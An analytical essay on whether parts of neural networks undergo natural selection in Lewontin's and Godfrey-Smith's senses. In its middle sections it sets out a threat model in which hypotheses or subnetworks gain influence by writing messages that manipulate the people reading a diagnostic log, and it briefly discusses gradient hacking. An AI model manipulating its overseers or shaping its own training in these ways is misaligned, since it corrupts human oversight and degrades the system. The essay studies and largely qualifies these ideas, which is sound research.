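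## What the equations do and do not establish about parts of a network

If removing one feature from a network let the others grow larger, that would show that the features compete, but not that they evolve. Some things also evolve without competing. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. Neither strain slows the other down, but natural selection still occurs if one divides faster. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* sets a stricter standard, treating competition over reproduction as a core attribute of populations that undergo natural selection in its full form. Both views assume that the members reproduce, and reproduction is harder to establish for neurons than competition.

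### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin sums up Darwin's theory in three principles: members of a population differ from one another, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and the fitness of parents correlates with that of their offspring. He states these principles without mentioning genes, so they can apply to anything from molecules to ecosystems.

Even so, they exclude some processes in which shares change. In the account of life's origin that Lewontin follows, the earliest organic molecules formed without existing molecules as templates. If some kinds built up faster than others, their shares followed the replicator equation. But existing molecules played no part in making new ones of the same kind, so there was no heredity and, for Lewontin, no natural selection.

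RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme are different, because each molecule can serve as a template. When experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA grows about 42,000-fold in an hour.

The name of the replicator equation can mislead, because a quantity can obey the equation without being a replicator. In the debate over units of selection, a replicator is something that makes copies of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* contrasts it with an interactor, which interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so affects how often replicators make copies. A quantity that obeys the equation need not be an interactor either.

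*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) corrects Lewontin's claim that fitness itself must be heritable. If tall parents have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting fitness. Godfrey-Smith defines evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to heritable variation that causes different rates of reproduction.

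A population can meet such conditions without the shares of its types changing. Suppose three short and three tall organisms reproduce asexually. Each short one has one short offspring, two of the tall ones have one tall offspring each, and the third tall one has four tall offspring and three short. This population meets the conditions because tall organisms have more offspring on average, and their offspring are taller on average, yet the next generation is again half short and half tall. Shares can also change in a population that doesn't meet the conditions.

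### What caused the growth

Godfrey-Smith's definition also requires that the trait itself cause the growth. Suppose that cats in the training pictures usually sit on sofas, so neurons that respond to cats tend to respond to sofas too. If only the response to sofas helps to lower the loss, the neurons that respond to both will gain mass. The selection term of the Price equation will then be positive for responding to cats, although that response did not cause the gain. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one response while leaving the other alone.

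Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, tried to derive the key condition for natural selection from the Price equation. He prefers a version in which the selection term is the covariance between fitness and the trait *after* the change, because the remaining term then doesn't involve fitness. On this view, natural selection requires that covariance to be nonzero. Godfrey-Smith objects that it can be nonzero even when all the parents are alike.

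The problem appears with two neurons that both respond to cats at a strength of 0.4 and have the same output weight. A training step then doubles the second neuron's output weight and raises its response to 0.6. The average response, weighted by output weight, rises from 0.4 to 0.533. The covariance between fitness and the new response is 0.033, so this counts as some selection under Okasha's condition. But the neurons responded equally to cats before the step, so a difference in that response can't have made the second neuron's weight grow faster. Godfrey-Smith is right that this isn't selection for responding to cats.

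Chance raises a similar difficulty. Okasha proposed dividing each individual's reproductive success into its expected value and a deviation from it, and attributing the deviations to drift. Godfrey-Smith replied that an individual can have the expected number of offspring by accident, so a match with expectation doesn't show what caused the result. Neither approach lets anyone infer selection from changes in shares alone.

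### Growth and reproduction

Neurons in ordinary training vary, and their masses grow at different rates because of what they compute. It is less clear whether they reproduce. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) starts from the idea that reproduction makes a new individual, and that this is caused mainly by specific existing individuals of the same kind. A neuron that doubles its mass doesn't make a new one, since the layer has as many neurons as before.

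In plants, growth is hard to distinguish from reproduction. A wood of thousands of aspens can be a single root system with many trunks, and a strawberry sends out runners that turn into new plants. Some biologists call all of this growth, because only sex produces a genetically new individual. On their view, a scattered clone of dandelions resembles one large tree that never grew a trunk.

Godfrey-Smith is more permissive. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, cites his view that new strawberry plants have what Darwinian change requires if they vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their distinctive traits. Even the branches of an oak can diverge, because a mutation in a branch's growing tip passes to the cells the tip later produces, but not to other branches.

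The mass of a neuron can't diverge in this way. When training turns the neuron, the old mass and the new mass turn together.

Growth could still arguably count as reproduction if we treat each unit of mass as an individual and each direction as a type. Mass grows in proportion to the mass already there, so existing mass helps produce new mass, and the new mass has the same direction. Under this interpretation, a layer of neurons meets Lewontin's conditions.

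Each dollar in a household's savings account also helps to produce new dollars, which earn the same rate of interest as the old ones. If this is enough to count as natural selection, then saying that neurons undergo natural selection means only that they grow at different percentage rates, which is already in the growth equation.

New individuals don't always need material from their parents. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins adopt its shape. *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* (Zhang and Li, 2025) counts this as reproduction because the old prion has a distinctive causal role in forming the new one. A neuron would reproduce in this sense if it made another neuron compute the same thing.

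In a two-layer network trained on squared error, gradient descent moves each neuron in a direction that reduces its overlap with the others, unless a better match with the target outweighs that effect. Neurons may still come to resemble each other because they all respond to the same data, but this resemblance is not inherited.

The algorithm of Rotskoff and colleagues does meet the conditions, because it copies neurons at rates that depend on their effect on the loss. Neurons are units of selection under that algorithm, but only because the researchers added the copying.

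### The case for persistence

Some philosophers think that selection does not require reproduction. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) uses an example from Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the tougher quartz grains survive. The average grain becomes more resistant over time, although no grain reproduces.

Bourrat simulates this with 5,000 "survivors". Each has a fixed chance of surviving one unit of time, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. After 10 units, about 411 should remain, and the average chance of survival should have risen from about 0.50 to 0.91. After 100 units, about 18 should remain, with an average of 0.98. By 400 units, the population has probably died out.

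Okasha calls this weak selection and holds that natural selection is interesting only among things that reproduce, because it can't lead to adaptations otherwise. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 definition excludes differences in survival that don't lead to differences in reproduction, but he describes this as a decision about where to draw a line through a grey area.

Bourrat replies that weak selection is continuous with the full process. In his simulations, a mutation that allows an individual to have offspring merely delays extinction unless the offspring inherit that ability. If they do, the population can maintain its size, and selection can then favour more reliable inheritance. Reproduction and heredity would thus be products of selection as well as conditions for its more powerful forms.

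Papale also drops the requirement of reproduction. In his account, a minimal form of natural selection requires only that members vary in ways that affect their fitness and that the population retains changes in its make-up, which he calls "memory". To produce adaptations, selection also requires regeneration, in which new members replace those that are lost.

Regeneration need not involve parents and offspring. In a model Papale describes, animals that host helpful microbes multiply more, but their young and their microbes then enter separate pools and combine at random. No combination of an animal and its microbes has particular parents, yet combinations with many helpful microbes become more common. Zhang and Li accept that persistence alone can produce weak selection but insist that complex adaptations in biology require lines of descent. *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units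 of Selection* argues more generally that a unit of selection need not be defined by heritable variation.

On the persistence view, parts of a network can undergo selection. In the networks that add numbers modulo 59, weight decay eliminates all but a few of the 29 circles, much as weathering wears away feldspar. The weights carry the result of each step into the next, so the population of circles has a memory. Pruning a network after training is an even simpler case.

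We can reasonably call this selection as long as we don't assume that the parts have properties that depend on reproduction. Quartz grains are hard, but they didn't become hard by outlasting feldspar. Similarly, weak selection among a network's parts explains why some remain, but not how they got their properties.

### How a hypothesis can gain by spoiling predictions

A part of an organism can spread while harming the organism. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that suppresses the normal version inside a cell, although moulds with only the mutant die. Some gene variants in house mice end up in more than their share of successful sperm, even though mice with two copies die or are sterile. In a small population, a variant that causes sterility can spread until the population dies out.

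Some AI safety researchers argue that Bayes' rule can produce a similar conflict. The rule raises the probability of any hypothesis that predicted better than the average, even if they all predicted badly. This is normally harmless because hypotheses don't affect what happens. But suppose each hypothesis is a program that can also write messages to a diagnostic log that people read and act on.

A message could make the world easier to predict. Suppose hypotheses A and B each have a probability of 0.5, and both give an event a probability of 0.8. If A's message leads people to make the event more likely, and both predictions rise to 0.95, the system's log loss when the event occurs falls from 0.22 to 0.05. But the two likelihoods are equal, so A's share stays at 0.5 even though its message caused the improvement.

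Now suppose A's message leads people to bring about a different event. A takes its own message into account and gives the new event a probability of 0.5. B doesn't, and gives it 0.1. When the event happens, A's share rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.83.$$

The system gave the event a probability of only 0.3, so its log loss is 1.20 instead of 0.22. A's log loss also rises, from 0.22 to 0.69, but A gains because B's rises even higher, to 2.30.

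A doesn't have to control the outcome completely. If the message works half the time and the usual event happens otherwise, A's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are exactly right, while B's are 0.1 and 0.8. The logarithm of the odds of A against B then rises on average by

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.57.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and B's. A hypothesis with accurate predictions therefore gains fastest when its influence on events favours the outcomes to which competing hypotheses assign the lowest probability.

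If A repeats the manipulation and B never adapts, A's share reaches 0.96 after the second round. The system's log loss falls to 0.84 in that round and then approaches A's loss of 0.69, but it never returns to 0.22. The regret bound still holds, since the system's total loss exceeds A's by less than $\ln 2$. But the bound only limits the system's loss relative to that of the best hypothesis on the events that actually happened, so it does not limit how much loss a hypothesis can add by changing those events.

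Rewarding relative success can also distort predictions. In a traditional forecasting competition, the contestant with the highest total score wins. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues disprove the common belief that contestants will report roughly what they believe if there are enough events, in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because it isn't winner-takes-all. Against a fixed rival, a hypothesis gains the most log odds on average by giving accurate probabilities. This incentive fails only when the hypothesis can influence events.

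The argument applies only to systems that implement hypotheses as programs, because a hypothesis in probability theory is a static statement, which can't write messages or want anything. The programs don't need desires for the argument to hold. Those that happen to write disruptive messages gain share, so they come to make up most of the system.

Another response is to remove the log. That would help in the example, but the system's predictions can also influence events, as when a forecast of a bank's failure leads customers to withdraw their money. A hypothesis gains by causing disruption only if it predicts that disruption better than its rivals do, and the argument requires at least one disruptive program in the original set.

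### From hypotheses to subnetworks

The same researchers have extended the argument to neural networks using the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. It holds that a large network contains small subnetworks, or "tickets", whose starting weights happen to suit them for training. If training mostly strengthens the best tickets and weakens the others, the network might behave like a collection of rival hypotheses. A harmful ticket could then keep its influence by creating situations that the others predict badly.

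Proponents of this extension acknowledge that Bayes' rule weighs many hypotheses against one another, whereas gradient descent gradually modifies a single one. They also concede that no such conflict can arise when the network can't influence its training set.

The extension also relies on a stronger claim than Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis. In their experiments, a subnetwork trained on its own could match the full network, but its weights still had to be trained. Their result therefore doesn't show that training leaves the subnetworks largely unchanged and only selects among them.

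Some training procedures let a network affect its own training data. In active learning, for example, the program might choose new examples on which the network is uncertain. A subnetwork could gain if the program chose examples on which that subnetwork does better than the others. Usually that would be desirable, because the subnetwork must know something about the data that the others don't. It becomes a problem only if what the subnetwork knows is something the network itself made up.

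### A shared loss and a relative score

In gradient descent, unlike in Bayes' rule, every weight follows the slope of the same loss. Like a gene that shares a payoff with other genes, a part of the network can't gain by increasing the loss, provided the calculated slope includes all of the part's effects.

To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose that A and B are two subnetworks, and the network averages their predictions using softmax shares. A writes the disruptive message with probability $m$, which training can adjust. With equal shares, the network's expected loss is about

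$$0.22 + 0.98\,m.$$

If the gradient includes the message's effect on events, the slope with respect to $m$ is 0.98, so training lowers $m$. The message would have increased A's share, but that does not affect this slope.

If the training program treats whatever event occurs as given data, the slope with respect to $m$ is zero, so training neither discourages nor encourages the message. The gradient of the log evidence with respect to A's softmax score is A's posterior probability minus its current share, or 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33. B's score falls at the same rate. A full step raises A's share to 0.66, compared with 0.83 under Bayes' rule. A still gains share for doing relatively well in a situation that it made worse.

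| | Effect on the message | Effect on A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with fixed hypotheses | None | Rises to 0.83 |
| Gradient includes the message's effect | Becomes less frequent | Still rises after a disruptive event |
| Gradient leaves out the message's effect | None | Rises to 0.66 |

In the middle row, A's share can still rise whenever a message gets through, but the messages become rarer as training continues.

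Unlike fixed hypotheses, the subnetworks learn. After the disruptive event, gradient descent also changes B so that it gives the event a higher probability next time. The update to each subnetwork is proportional to its posterior probability, so at first it is five times larger for A than for B. But once B also gives the event a probability of 0.5, the message no longer increases A's share. A can keep its advantage only if it has information that B lacks, such as whether a message has gone out. Subnetworks that share earlier layers will often have access to the same information.

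Following a gradient that leaves out part of the network's influence can raise the loss even when no parts compete. Suppose a network with a single weight predicts that a share price will change by $x$ percent, and traders react so that it actually changes by $2x + 1$ percent. The squared error is $(x+1)^2$, so a prediction of −1 would be exactly right. Starting from $x = 0$, the true slope is 2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction to −0.2 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.64. But if the program treats the actual price change as fixed, it calculates a slope of −2, so the step moves the prediction to 0.2 and raises the loss to 1.44, and further steps raise it more.

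A rising loss is therefore not evidence that a subnetwork has become selfish. In this example, the loss rises because the program calculates the slope incorrectly, and the network has no subnetworks that could compete.

How often such a gap arises depends on the kind of training. When a language model learns to predict a fixed collection of text, its outputs don't affect the text, so no part of the model can gain by changing the data. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect what it encounters. Training normally counts harm that reduces the reward in the same episode, which discourages the action that caused it. Harm that appears only in later episodes may go uncounted, as may the effects of a deployed model on the data that developers later use to train it.

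The replicator equation applies to a subnetwork only if the subnetwork has a share that depends on its relative success. Explicit mixing weights provide such a share, and outgoing weights can play a similar role. But a subnetwork whose effects the gradient doesn't capture won't automatically gain share. Its harmful behaviour may leave its influence unchanged or reduce it.

The same reasoning applies to helpful behaviour. Suppose one program in an evolving population of predictors makes the next example easier for all of them. The helpful program leaves no more descendants than the others, because they all benefit. Gradient descent, which changes a single program instead of comparing many, doesn't reward the help either if it calculates the gradient on each example separately.

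### Where new variants come from

Natural selection is known mainly for explaining complex adaptations such as the eye, which require many rounds of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that even when the conditions for one cycle hold, explaining adaptation also requires the cycle to repeat.

Repetition matters because selection changes which genotype the next mutation is likely to occur in. Suppose an adaptation needs two mutations, and each has a one in a million chance of occurring at any birth. In a population of a million, the first mutation appears about once per generation. If only one individual carries it at a time, the second mutation has only a one in a million chance per generation of appearing alongside it. But if the first mutation is useful by itself and spreads to everyone, the second will appear alongside it about once per generation.

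Following Godfrey-Smith, Papale uses this to separate explanations of why a trait became common or rare (distribution explanations) from explanations of how it arose (origin explanations). Selection among survivors can explain distribution, but it is much harder to explain origins this way because the population usually dies out before useful mutations can accumulate.

The parts of a network don't die out, so training has plenty of time to improve them. New features also appear, and later ones build on earlier ones. For instance, a neuron that detects wheels can use the output of neurons that detect curves. The results of this cumulative process can be as intricate and well suited to a task as many biological adaptations.

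But gradient descent produces those improvements by computing which small change to each weight would lower the loss and making that change directly, rather than by trying out variants of a neuron and keeping the better ones. When a neuron turns towards a more useful direction, the gradient accounts for the new direction, and growth accounts only for how much influence the neuron then has.

Godfrey-Smith allows that natural selection can act on variation already biased towards useful changes, but says that selection then matters less to the explanation. Ordinary training is an extreme case, because useful features could still appear if we froze the neurons' masses and let only their directions change.

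Bourrat draws on the philosopher Robert Brandon's distinction between two senses of "adaptation": any property that makes its possessor fitter, and a property that exists because of past natural selection. A neuron's ability to detect curves can be an adaptation in the first sense if it increases the neuron's growth rate, but it isn't one in the second sense, because training didn't produce it by selecting among reproducing neurons.

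This difference affects what we should expect the parts to be good at. Selection can build a trait as complex as a driving gene's poison and antidote because, over many generations, variants that drive more strongly leave more copies. Gradient descent instead refines a subnetwork according to the common loss. It might give more influence to a subnetwork that happens to produce disruptive messages, but it wouldn't make those messages more effective if the gradient didn't reflect their effects.

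A subnetwork that could plan might improve its messages deliberately. This is close to what people mean by gradient hacking, and the replicator equation gives no reason to think it likely or impossible. Ordinary training might produce the ability to plan because planning lowers the loss, and a subnetwork might then use that ability for something else. This depends on what the subnetwork computes, so evidence for it would have to come from studying the subnetwork's computations and behaviour.

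Copying neurons, as Rotskoff and colleagues do, doesn't by itself create new variants, because a copy stays identical to its original. Each line of identical neurons can still improve as the gradient moves it, and later copies inherit the improvement. But the number of different neurons can only fall as lines die out. Inserting new random neurons adds variety, but they inherit nothing from the existing ones.

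A program could easily complete the set of conditions by copying successful neurons, adding a small random change to each copy, and repeating this throughout training. Neurons would then evolve by cumulative selection alongside gradient descent. If the program chose which neurons to copy by a score other than their effect on the common loss, traits that raised that score could accumulate even as the network got worse, though gradient descent would push against them.

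| Conclusion | What it needs beyond the equation | Whether ordinary training meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts undergo weak selection | Differences between parts that cause some to last longer or grow more | Yes, as when weight decay removes most of the circles |
| Parts are units of selection in the full sense | Parts that produce new parts like themselves, at rates that depend on their traits | No. Neurons grow and turn but don't reproduce |
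| A part gains while the network loses | A harmful effect that the gradient misses, and a share that rises with relative success | Not on fixed data. Possible when the network affects its later training data |
| Parts become adapted through cumulative selection | Repeated selection among reproducing parts, with a continuing supply of new heritable variants | No. The gradient improves each part directly |
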